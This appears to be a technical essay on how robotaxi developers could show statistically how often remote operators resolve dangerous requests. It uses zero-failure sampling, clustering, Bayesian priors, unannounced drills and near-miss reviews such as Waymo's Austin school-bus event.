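If one request in 10,000 were a demand (an invented rate), collecting 299 demands would take about 3 million requests, and collecting 2,995 would take about 30 million.

A fleet that drove Waymo's four million miles a week and made one request every 100 miles would meet four demands a week and need about 75 weeks to reach 299. If those demands were spread evenly over ten hazards, collecting 299 of each would take more than 14 years.

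Mislabelling harmless requests as demands can also inflate the measured success rate. Suppose reviewers sort 3 million requests and wrongly label one harmless request in 1,000 as a demand. They will count about 3,000 false demands along with 299 real ones. If operators resolve all the false ones but only 80% of the real ones, their measured success rate is 98%. A second, more careful review of everything labelled a demand would remove most of this error.

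Using all requests without sorting them would be worse. The tasks in Waymo's letter range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. If an agent correctly judges whether a back seat is clean 10,000 times, that provides no evidence about how well the agent handles school buses. ASTM's standard for samples without failures assumes random sampling from the population in question, which here means demands of one kind.

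Rarity can also make people worse at spotting hazards. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed five online experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether they showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. In four of the experiments, hazards appeared in either 50% or 4% of the clips. Even for the most dangerous quarter of the hazards, people missed at least twice as large a share when hazards were rare, but the samples were small and this effect was statistically clear only in the experiment where participants were told after every clip whether they were right.

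Remote assistants usually have seconds to look at a scene, so the effect may not be the same size for them. But a demand that makes up one request in 10,000 is far rarer than anything in these experiments, and *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that such effects tend to grow as hazards become rarer. A high score on a set of prompts in which half are dangerous could therefore be too optimistic. The same concern applies to unannounced drills, which can supply extra trials of rare hazards.

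### Results that come in clusters

The calculations so far assume that each demand is an independent trial. In practice, some operators are better than others, so one person's results tend to be similar. People on the same shift may also tire together, and Interiano says Aurora's specialists work 12 hours at a time. A single incident can cause the same problem for several vehicles at once.

A standard approximation shows how much this costs. If demands come in groups of m, the required number grows by a factor of

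1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With 50 demands per operator and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the 299 successes become about 1,030. Conversely, 299 clean demands in groups of 50 are worth about 87 independent ones, and they rule out a failure rate of 3.4% rather than 1%.

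Spreading the demands over more operators reduces the number needed. With ten demands per operator, the factor falls to 1.45 and the developer needs about 434 successes from 44 operators, instead of 1,030 from 21. A small team may never be able to prove a high rate. At this correlation, one operator's record can never count for more than 20 independent trials (1 ÷ 0.05), however many demands it includes, so a team of ten can never provide the equivalent of more than 200. May Mobility says in its letter that it employs "a relatively small number" of remote assistants. The company could support a claim of about 95%, but might struggle to support 99% unless its operators perform very similarly.

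A developer cannot estimate the correlation from a record without failures, because every group has the same failure count of zero. The developer has to assume a value, perhaps based on errors on routine prompts, and check how much the required number of interventions changes if the correlation is higher.

If an assessor suspects that test results may cluster, a growing run of successes can first raise and then lower the confidence the assessor can defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows this for an assessor who is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. A very long clean run could mean that the system is reliable, but it could also mean that the tests were easy or that nobody noticed the failures. The decline disappears if the system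 might be perfect, which may be plausible for simple software but not for a person. This result is a worst case, because the paper always uses the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the assessor's stated ones, but it is still a good reason to check a spotless record for missed demands.

A surge, such as the one during the San Francisco blackout, is an extreme case of clustering. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 demands in a year and operators answer 200 of them late, all in the same hour. The failure rate is 2%, but this estimate is much less precise than one from 10,000 independent demands, because the 200 late answers had one cause. Their correlation is close to 1, so together they amount to about one independent trial. The next year could easily have no such hour, or three. The developer should therefore treat the late answers as one event when calculating the uncertainty of the rate, while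 still counting all 200 when assessing the danger to the public.

For the same reason, thousands of on-time answers on quiet days show very little about whether answers will be on time in the next surge. A company that has handled three surges without a late answer can say with 95% confidence only that its chance of having a late answer during a surge is below 63%.

### Starting from a prior estimate

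Bayesian methods let a developer combine field results with an estimate it made beforehand, so it may need fewer demands. The robotaxi example gave an estimated failure rate of 10% with a plausible range of 3% to 30%. A convenient way to write down such a belief is to treat it as a small amount of imaginary data, here one failure in ten demands. (Statisticians call this a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9.) The updated average is then

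(1 + failures seen) ÷ (10 + demands seen)

After 50 demands with no failures, the estimated failure rate is 1/60, or 1.7%. If two of the 50 had failed, it would be 3/60, or 5%.

A safety case needs a cautious upper limit on the failure rate more than it needs an average. The next table shows this limit for three starting beliefs. In each case, there is a 95% probability that the operators' true failure rate is below the limit.

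| Prior belief | Before any data | After 50 successes | After 500 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 10 | 55% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 failure in 10 | 28% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 failure in 100 | 3% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

After 50 successes, the most optimistic belief gives a limit one-fifth as high as the most pessimistic one does, and nearly all of the difference comes from the prior. Even after 500 successes, someone who started with the first belief could not quite support a claim of 99%. Zhao and colleagues warn that when there are few or no failures, conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to such assumptions. Competent analysts' estimates of human error can differ by a factor of ten, so a developer could choose a favourable prior without doing anything obviously wrong.

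Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to have the assessor state only what the evidence can justify, then calculate with the least favourable belief that fits. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that operators fail at most 0.5% of demands, and wants to be 95% confident that they fail at most 1%. The least favourable belief puts 75% of the probability on exactly 0.5% and the other 25% just above 1%. The odds that the claim is true start at 3 to 1, and each success multiplies them by 0.995 ÷ 0.99. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 367 successes. It would take 149 if the assessor started with 90% confidence and 585 with 50%.

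This makes the disagreement over the prior visible, but someone still has to justify the 75%. If a credit holds under an optimistic prior but fails under a reasonable pessimistic one, the developer needs more data.

### When old evidence expires

A developer that collects demands for 75 weeks will probably change something during that time. Salako and Muhammad say that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. For a remote operator, a change is significant if it affects which demands arise, what the operator sees, how quickly somebody answers, or what the vehicle does with the answer.

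Software updates can raise operators' failure rate even if the operators do nothing differently. Waymo says in its letter that improvements have materially reduced its requests per mile. Suppose a fleet meets 900 easy demands, of which operators fail 1%, and 100 hard ones, of which they fail 10%. If an update lets the vehicles handle 800 of the easy ones alone, the operators' overall failure rate rises from 1.9% to 5.5%. The service has become safer, but the old rate no longer applies.

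Some changes affect only part of the record. Giving each operator twice as many vehicles makes old waiting times irrelevant, but evidence about how well operators read a school bus's signals may still apply if they aren't more rushed. A new screen layout does not affect the network but may change operators' judgement, as the amber border did in Bogg and Birrell's experiment. New staff, a new control centre or longer shifts could also change how people perform. A developer that wants to keep old data after such a change should have to explain why the change does not matter.

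The developer could also give old data less weight, for example by counting each old demand as a fifth of a new one. Then 1,000 clean demands from before an update would count as 200, and the developer would need 99 more for a 99% claim. But the developer can't use the old data to justify the fraction. Other methods assume that the new version is no worse than the old, which is often in dispute. Detecting whether the error rate has changed also requires new results.

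If a developer can't use data from earlier versions, frequent updates limit the success rate it can demonstrate. With four demands a week and a significant change every six weeks, it gets 24 demands per version. If operators resolve all 24, the developer can rule out a failure rate of 11.7% or more, which supports a credit of about 88%.

### Claiming less when data are few

Salako and Muhammad describe how an assessor with a fixed testing budget can look for the strongest claim it will support. By the same reasoning, for each hazard, a developer should credit remote operators with a success rate no higher than the lower 95% confidence limit, calculated from the demands since the last significant change. If there were no failures in n demands, that limit is 0.05 to the power 1/n. Collins tabulates limits for records with and without failures.

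| Independent demands | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% | 60.6% | 39.3% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 90.9% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| 500 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% |

The developer should reduce the number of demands to allow for clustering before it uses the table, but count every failure in full. Suppose operators have handled 20 demands each since a new screen layout, and have resolved all 240. With a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the 240 demands count as 123 independent ones and support a credit of 97.6%. If operators had failed to resolve one of the 240, the credit would be 96.2%.

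In a fleet that meets 100 demands per million miles, a credit of 97.6% leaves 2.4 of them unresolved, compared with 1 at the 99% the developer might have hoped to claim. If the safety case allows only 1 unresolved demand per million miles, the developer has to reduce the demand rate to about 42 per million miles until it has enough evidence to claim more. It could do this by keeping its vehicles off the roads where the hazard is most common.

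## What unannounced drills can show

When real situations requiring remote intervention are too rare to show how well operators handle them, a developer can stage some in unannounced drills. The tester knows the correct response in advance and can present a hazard far more often than the fleet would encounter it.

Suppose a fleet raises 40,000 requests a week, of which four are demands. If the developer adds one drill for every 1,000 requests, it gets 40 staged demands a week. A sample of 299 demands is enough to support a 99% claim if every one succeeds, and the developer could collect that many in under eight weeks with drills instead of 75 weeks without them. But the claim would cover only drills, so the developer would still have to show that its operators do as well when the danger is real.

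### Designing a drill

The tester finds recorded scenes of each hazard that the safety case relies on the operator to handle. The correct answer for each scene must come from evidence other than the first operator's response, such as footage from a school bus's own cameras. The tester can also alter a recording, perhaps by adding flashing lights to a parked bus. The drills also need harmless versions of the dangerous scenes, because if every bus were loading children, an operator who always answered "Yes" would score 100%.

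A replay works well when the operator only has to give the vehicle a short answer, but less well when the operator draws a path, because the vehicle should then move and the traffic around it should react. The tester then needs a simulation built from the recording, and an artificial-looking picture could show the operator that it is a drill.

Software then places the scene in the live queue at a random time, with a believable vehicle number, location and weather. Supervisors on the shift should not know about the drill either, since they might watch the operator more closely. The tester sets the deadline beforehand and scores the response time and the correctness of the answer. In the debrief, the tester should ask whether the operator suspected a drill, and only then reveal that it was one.

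A drill must not create a danger of its own. The safest drill has no connection to any real vehicle, so the operator's commands can reach only a simulated one. A remote operator called 911 after the Santa Monica collision, so during a staged collision such calls should go to the tester instead.

Each drill also occupies an operator who could be answering a real request. The developer should keep a spare operator on duty and end a drill as soon as real requests start to queue. Drills will therefore provide little evidence about surges in requests.

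Operators should know that drills happen, but not when. The penalty for failing one matters too. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it "imposes instant decertification for mistakes". If it applied that rule to drills, its agents would have a strong reason to watch for drills and warn each other.

### Expected and unexpected emergencies

Research on airline pilots shows why it matters that the operator does not know a drill is coming. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute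 stress* lists the emergencies as a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, and adds that surprised pilots took longer to respond.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, separated surprise from the difficulty of the emergency by giving 20 pilots the same stall twice. In one run, the pilots knew the stall would begin as they passed a landmark. Before the other, the researchers told them the study had moved on to spatial illusions, and just as the stall began, asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle. Half the pilots did the surprise run first.

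| Part of the recovery procedure | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pitching the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pitched down promptly and long enough to avoid repeated warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. The sickness question probably caused some of that delay, because it drew the pilots' eyes away from their instruments. All of them recovered without a dramatic loss of height, even those who departed from the procedure. In another simulator experiment, described in PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt*, no pilot crashed after an expected engine failure, but only 54.5% landed safely after an unexpected one.

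Landman and colleagues' pilots pitched down first 80% of the time when they expected the test but 30% of the time when it surprised them, so an announced test alone would have overstated their performance under surprise. The gap may be smaller for remote assistants, because every request alerts them that a vehicle needs help and only its content can surprise them. It could be larger for someone who has to notice a problem without receiving a request. Nobody appears to have measured the gap in either case.

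### Airport screeners and lifeguards

Airports already run something close to an unannounced drill. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener it was fake once they spot it. Many countries require the system, and screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must retrain (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

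Covert tests cover more of the security process. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests reported in 2015, in which US government agents got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so misread X-ray images cannot explain all the failures. Similarly, a replayed prompt can measure a remote operator's judgement but not the reliability of the whole chain.

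Lifeguards have also done badly in unannounced tests. Water Safety Guy's *Lifeguard Red-Shirt Drills Can Give False Results* reports that Ellis & Associates, a lifeguard training company, dropped about 500 manikins into American pools without telling the guards on duty. Over 90% of the guards took longer than the industry's ten-second standard to notice the manikin. Only 43% noticed it within 30 seconds, and 14% still hadn't noticed it after three minutes.

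Water Safety Guy objects that the organisations behind such tests wanted to prove that lifeguarding needed improvement. One of them, Poseidon Technologies, sold equipment for detecting drowning swimmers. A manikin is also an imperfect stand-in because it does not struggle before it sinks. These are reasons to be careful about treating the percentages as the miss rate for real drownings, but they do not make a three-minute delay acceptable.

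Redwoods Group's *Aquatic DROP Drills*, a guide for pool managers, suggests varying how the device enters the water so that guards cannot predict it. It also recommends separate checks on whether glare or cloudy water hides the bottom of the pool. A robotaxi company could make a similar check on visibility by showing each failed drill to a second person with unlimited time. If that person cannot find the hazard either, the company should improve the camera view rather than retrain the operator.

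### Why people miss rare hazards

In the experiment that first drew wide attention to this problem, people searched simulated baggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell a target from other things. It mainly made them want more evidence before they reported one. Signal detection theory represents these two things as sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

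share of hazards reported = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of harmless scenes reported as hazards = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An operator with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 reports 84% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless scenes. If months of harmless prompts push the criterion up to 1, the same operator, with unchanged eyesight and knowledge, reports only 50% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless scenes.

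Professionals showed about the same shift as novices. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, possibly because journals favoured striking results. Caruso and colleagues also found a bigger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Remote operators seldom get such immediate feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate how much operators miss.

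Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, did remove the effect. But that method gives an alarm on every harmless picture, and the effect came back when people then had to say whether the item they had picked was a target.

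### How drills change what they measure

Inserting known targets is one of the few remedies that have worked when people miss rare targets, so drills may improve the performance they are meant to measure. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 50 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the 250 ordinary trials contained a T. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, which raised the share with a target to 25%. With these extra trials, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. A later experiment suggested that they did better because targets seemed more common, and not simply because of the feedback.

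When students had to look for both T and O but the extra trials contained only one of them, they got better at finding only that one. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that they looked sooner at letters that resembled the one they had been tested on most, but did not inspect more letters. Drills about school buses may therefore do nothing to help an operator notice a fallen power line.

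Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version that used short bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan, though double reading is a demanding comparison.

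In the fleet with 40 drills a week, dangerous prompts would become 11 times as common. They would still make up only about one request in 900, and few experiments have tested rates below one in 100, so nobody knows how much this would improve operators' attention. The developer could find out by randomly assigning operators to receive either one drill per 1,000 requests or one per 250. If the operators who get more drills do clearly better, the drills are affecting the result.

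Extra alertness caused by drills would be good for safety. A developer that runs drills permanently can fairly count it as part of its operators' normal performance. But the developer should count it only for the kinds of hazard it drills, and should reassess it if it runs fewer drills.

When operators recognise drills, their scores are also a poor guide to how they handle real requests. Suppose they recognise 30% of drills and get all of those right, but resolve only 90% of the rest. Their measured failure rate will be 7%, when the true rate is 10%. Landman and colleagues checked for this by questioning the pilots afterwards. None had expected the hidden stall, and on average they rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10, against 1.4 for the announced one. Landman and colleagues point out that Casner and colleagues reported no such check.

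A developer could also show operators 20 past sessions, half of them drills, and ask which were drills. An operator who was guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If many operators score that high, the drills need better disguise.

### What developers do instead

The letters that Markey's office published together with Interiano's describe a good deal of testing, but none describes an unannounced drill. Waymo trains its agents on recordings of real events. Agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before they handle live ones, and they recertify every six months. Team leads also review a sample of live sessions. Tesla's operators practise on simulated cases, and a team lead must pass them before they go live. May Mobility builds training simulations from sessions that an agent could have handled better. Motional's agents practise on a closed course.

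Agents presumably know when they are taking a certification test, so the test measures what they can do when they expect to be examined. Casner's pilots performed perfectly under roughly those conditions. Sampled audits such as Waymo's and Tesla's cover ordinary work, but a random sample will contain hardly any demands. If one request in 10,000 is a demand, an auditor who reviews 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one.

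Waymo and May Mobility already have recorded events that they can replay or simulate, probably the most expensive part of a drill programme. They would still need to put these events into the live queue without their agents noticing.

### Testing whether the machine asks for help

A drill that begins with a request for remote help cannot show whether the vehicle would have sent that request itself. To test that, the developer has to put a real vehicle in a situation where it needs help, and can do so on a closed course.

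Fault injection means deliberately causing something to go wrong, for example by smearing a camera lens, giving the vehicle an outdated map or cutting its data link. Engineers can also stage scenes that the software may misread, such as a dummy pedestrian in unusual clothing or a patch of wet concrete, both similar to cases Koopman has described. The vehicle should run the same software as the fleet and have a test driver ready to stop it.

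The vehicle may handle the problem safely by itself, request help while there is still time, or do neither. Only the last is a missed demand. The tester should also record how late each request came.

Suppose a vehicle requests help in time in 45 of 50 staged scenes that need a remote operator, and operators resolve 97% of drills. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of 87%, which is valid only if the drills used the same kinds of scene. The scenes that a vehicle barely detects as trouble may also be the ones that confuse operators.

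A better test sends the closed-course vehicle's request through the live queue to an operator who thinks the vehicle is on a public road. This tests the whole chain, much as undercover agents test a whole checkpoint. Here the operator's answer reaches a real vehicle, so the test driver must be able to overrule it. The course also needs to look like a street, or the operator will realise the request is a test.

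In closed-course tests, as in any designed test, engineers can stage only the hazards they have thought of. A vehicle is perhaps least likely to request help with hazards they did not anticipate, so the success rate on staged scenes is likely to be higher than the rate on the road.

### Comparing drills with real requests

Before a developer adds drill results to field results, it should check that operators perform equally well in both. It has to compare similar cases rather than the two overall rates, because the drills may contain harder scenes, fewer night shifts or more experienced staff.

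One way to arrange this is to reuse real requests. The developer takes 200 requests that operators answered in the field and whose right answers it has since established, then replays each one as a hidden drill to a randomly chosen colleague who has not seen it. The scene is identical, so any consistent difference must come from the drill itself or from the conditions under which the operator answered. Suppose these are the results:

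| | Right in the drill | Wrong in the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the field | 180 | 4 |
| Wrong in the field | 14 | 2 |

Operators were right in 184 of 200 scenes in the field (92%) and in 194 of the same 200 in the drill (97%). Only the 18 scenes with different results can show whether drills are easier. Operators got 14 of these right only in the drill and 4 only in the field. If drills were no easier, the split would be about even, and one at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so this developer should not pool its drill and field results.

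The developer must choose the 200 requests at random, or at least without regard to how well the first operator did. If it replayed mainly requests that had gone badly, as May Mobility does for training, the second operators would look better than the first even if drills made no difference.

A small comparison can find no difference even when one exists. With 50 separate cases of each kind and an observed success rate of 96% in both, the true rates could still differ by nearly eight percentage points. The developer should decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate and collect enough cases to rule out a larger one.

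For the rarest hazards there will be no field cases to compare with drills, so the developer has to estimate the difference from more common hazards. In the example, operators failed 16 times in the field and 6 times in drills, or 2.7 times as often in the field. If they failed 2% of drills about a rare hazard, a cautious developer would assume a failure rate of at least 5% on the road. This assumes the ratio is the same for both hazards, but it could well be higher for the rare one, since operators have had less chance to get used to it.

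## What near-miss reviews and error trends can show

Drills test operators only on hazards that somebody thought to stage. Reviews of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) can uncover failures that no tester imagined, because they start from what happened on the road. Few near misses involving a remote operator are public. Probably the best documented occurred in Austin on January 12, 2026, when a Waymo vehicle drove past a school bus that was loading children.

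### The Austin event step by step

At about 7:55 am, in clear daylight, the bus was stopped in the right-hand lane of a five-lane street. According to the NTSB, the empty Waymo came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. A fourth passed after the Waymo had sent remote assistance a question about the bus's signals but before the agent wrongly answered "No". The Waymo drove on with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

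*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists five steps that remote help depends on. The table applies them to Austin and adds what an ordinary session log would probably contain.

| Step | What happened | Likely log entry |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects a problem and reduces the risk | It stopped for the bus | Vehicle stopped |
| It calls for help | It sent a prompt | Request sent |
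| A skilled agent is available | An agent in Michigan took the request | Agent connected |
| The agent understands the scene | The agent answered "No" while the signals were on | Answer received |
| The agent has the authority to act | The vehicle acted on the answer | Vehicle moving, session closed |

Every entry in the last column looks normal. The error can be seen only by comparing the answer with the actual state of the signals.

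Nobody has publicly explained why the agent was wrong. The lights may have been hard to see on the screen, or the agent may have misread the question or pressed the wrong button. Passing traffic is another possible cause. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the vehicle to send its question, although NTSB gives only the order of events. If the cars did make the software uncertain, they could have misled the agent too.

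Each of these causes needs a different remedy, and a reviewer can hardly tell them apart without seeing what the agent saw. May Mobility told Senator Markey that, once a session ends, it does not keep the raw data streamed to its agents. But it does record their screens, which may be more useful for identifying the cause.

The NTSB has since widened its investigation to include a Waymo that passed another Austin school bus on March 25, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). It had not published a probable cause by September 2026. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

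### The red-light error

Even less public information is available about the San Francisco case in which a remote operator sent a Waymo through a red light. According to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, it happened in January 2024, and the crossing vehicle was a moped whose rider fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the Waymo.

Waymo's crash report to NHTSA almost certainly describes the same event. In the copy on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), the vehicle is waiting at a red light when it starts to move. It detects the moped and brakes to a stop. The rider also brakes, falls on the wet road and slides to a stop in front of the Waymo without touching it.

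Waymo did not mention a remote operator in the crash report's narrative, so anyone counting operator errors from these reports would have missed this one. Waymo says it filed the report because a passenger thought the moped might be damaged. If the rider had stayed upright, there might have been no report.

### Which sessions to review, and how

A developer that reviews only crashes and complaints will miss most errors of this kind. Austin's school bus drivers had not told their district about any Waymo passing them. The district checked its bus footage only after an incident in Georgia made the news, and found 20 illegal passes since August 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Aurora's protocols have a similar weakness if the company applies them literally. They require a safety analysis after an event such as a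 crash "with a remote assistance session active", Interiano writes, but the harm from a wrong answer may come after the session has closed.

Reviewers should therefore sample ordinary sessions as well. Suppose operators handle 100,000 sessions in a month. Reviewers check 200 of these because of complaints or alarms and find 60 errors. They also check 2,000 of the remaining sessions at random and find 20 errors, or 1%. This suggests that the remaining sessions contain about 1,000 errors, so complaints and alarms would have exposed only about 6% of the total. The estimate is rough, because finding 20 errors in a sample of 2,000 is consistent with about 600 to 1,500 errors in the month. Reviewers can also sample prompts about serious hazards more heavily, as long as they correct for this when calculating the overall rate.

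Reviewers should not know how a session ended, because people tend to judge a decision more harshly once they know it turned out badly. They could watch the operator's screen up to the moment the operator answered, then write down the answer they would have given. Somebody else would then determine the right answer from later footage or an outside source, such as the bus's cameras. If the reviewers make the same mistake as the operator, the picture or the wording of the prompt is probably at fault.

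Two people should judge each case separately, and the developer should measure how well they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 20 of 1,000 sessions as errors, but only 10 of these are the same sessions. They agree on 98% of all sessions, mostly because they agree that nothing went wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

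kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.961, so kappa is about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The reviewers may need a clearer definition of an error before anyone relies on their counts.

### What would have happened without the operator

To decide whether an operator prevented harm, a reviewer has to judge what would have happened without a response. In the Austin event, the agent introduced the danger only if the vehicle would otherwise have waited. If it would have driven on anyway, the event was a failed demand, meaning that the agent was called on to prevent the danger and didn't.

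Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses makes both possible. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its vehicles sometimes stopped for a bus, wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the bus's signals were still on. Waymo had updated all affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, but Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the update worked, because most of the violations came after it. If the fault remained, the vehicle might have passed the bus in January even without bad advice.

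Simulation can help here because a developer can rerun its own software. Waymo could replay the recording of the Austin event on the software version the vehicle used that day, both with the answer "Yes" and without an answer. If the vehicle stayed where it was in every run without an answer, that would be strong evidence that the agent's reply caused the pass.

Human behaviour is harder to simulate, and the result can depend on where the simulation starts. Waymo used a model to judge its collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), the company said its vehicle detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The model estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

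That comparison assumes the human driver also arrives at 17 mph. The braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop a car travelling at 15 mph within the same distance, because braking distance depends on the change in squared speed, and 17² − 6² = 253 exceeds 15² = 225. A driver who had slowed down a little near the school might have avoided the child. Simulating a remote operator's intervention requires similar assumptions about how long the vehicle waits for an answer and how patient the drivers behind it are.

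It is more honest for reviewers to record a probability than a yes or no:

harm prevented = chance of harm without the answer − chance of harm with it

Suppose a vehicle stops just beyond a bend and asks a remote operator for help. In 1,000 simulated versions of the scene, 30 end in a crash if nobody responds and 5 if the vehicle follows the operator's path. The operator therefore prevented 0.025 crashes on average. This figure can be negative if the operator gives a wrong answer. Adding up the figures for a random sample of sessions would estimate the operators' net benefit after subtracting the harm they cause.

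If one plausible model of how other drivers behave gives 30 crashes and another gives 120, the reviewers should report both results. Neither model can account for a pedestrian the vehicle's sensors never recorded, unless the developer adds the pedestrian from another source.

### Sorting errors before counting them

An error trend is useful only if it counts errors of the same kind, as Waymo's public mistakes show. In addition to the cases in Austin and San Francisco, *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* describes a vehicle that became confused among traffic cones and stalled for several minutes at a time. Waymo said its remote team had instructed the car incorrectly, but didn't say what the mistake was.

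| Event | Source of the error | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school buses, autumn 2025 | Software, according to Waymo's recall report | Went when it should have waited |
| Austin school bus, January 2026 | Agent's answer | Went when it should have waited |
| San Francisco red light, 2024 | Operator's command | Went when it should have waited |
| Traffic cones | Remote team's instruction, details unknown | Moved, then stalled again between two lanes |

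In the first two rows, the vehicles passed school buses for different reasons. Retraining agents would not have corrected the software, and the software update may not stop a vehicle from following an agent's wrong answer. The total number of "school bus violations" could therefore fall sharply while agents remained just as likely to misread a bus's signals. A good classification would record the hazard, whether the agent wrongly sent the vehicle forward or held it back, and the likely cause, such as a poor picture or a slip.

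### Opportunities and difficulty

A developer should divide each error count by the number of comparable opportunities for error. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo said it had received no school bus citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, but it also includes four or five months of term. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations in about seven weeks in autumn 2025. Even at only one citation a month during term, the chance of receiving none in four and a half months would have been about 1% (e to the power −4.5).

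The lack of citations is therefore a good sign if police and school districts looked for violations as carefully as before. It does not show whether the agents improved, because they may have received fewer requests from the software, or Waymo's vehicles may have encountered fewer school buses.

A fair comparison of robotaxis and human drivers at school buses requires knowing how many loading buses each group met and how many it passed. Koopman's rough calculation suggests that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. He says Waymo claims its record was better to begin with. On the street in Austin, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

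A software update that removes easy requests can also hide an improvement in operators' performance. Suppose again that operators get 1% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones wrong, which gives an overall error rate of 1.9% when nine in ten requests are easy. If an update leaves equal numbers of easy and hard requests, and operators improve to error rates of 0.8% and 8%, their overall error rate still rises to 4.4%.

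The developer can remove this effect by applying the new error rates to the old mix of requests:

0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.52%

With the same mix of easy and hard requests, the error rate has fallen by a fifth. This comparison works only if reviewers label each request as easy or hard from the conditions alone, before they know whether the operator got it right. Otherwise they may call a request hard because the operator failed.

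### How many sessions it takes to see a change

Suppose a developer wants to know whether new training has halved its operators' error rate from 2% to 1%. The number of sessions it has to audit in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 sessions before the training and another 2,300 after it. At two minutes per session, two reviewers would need about 150 hours between them for each period, which a large company could easily afford.

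To detect a smaller change, such as a fall from 2% to 1.5%, the developer would have to audit far more sessions, about 10,800 in each period.

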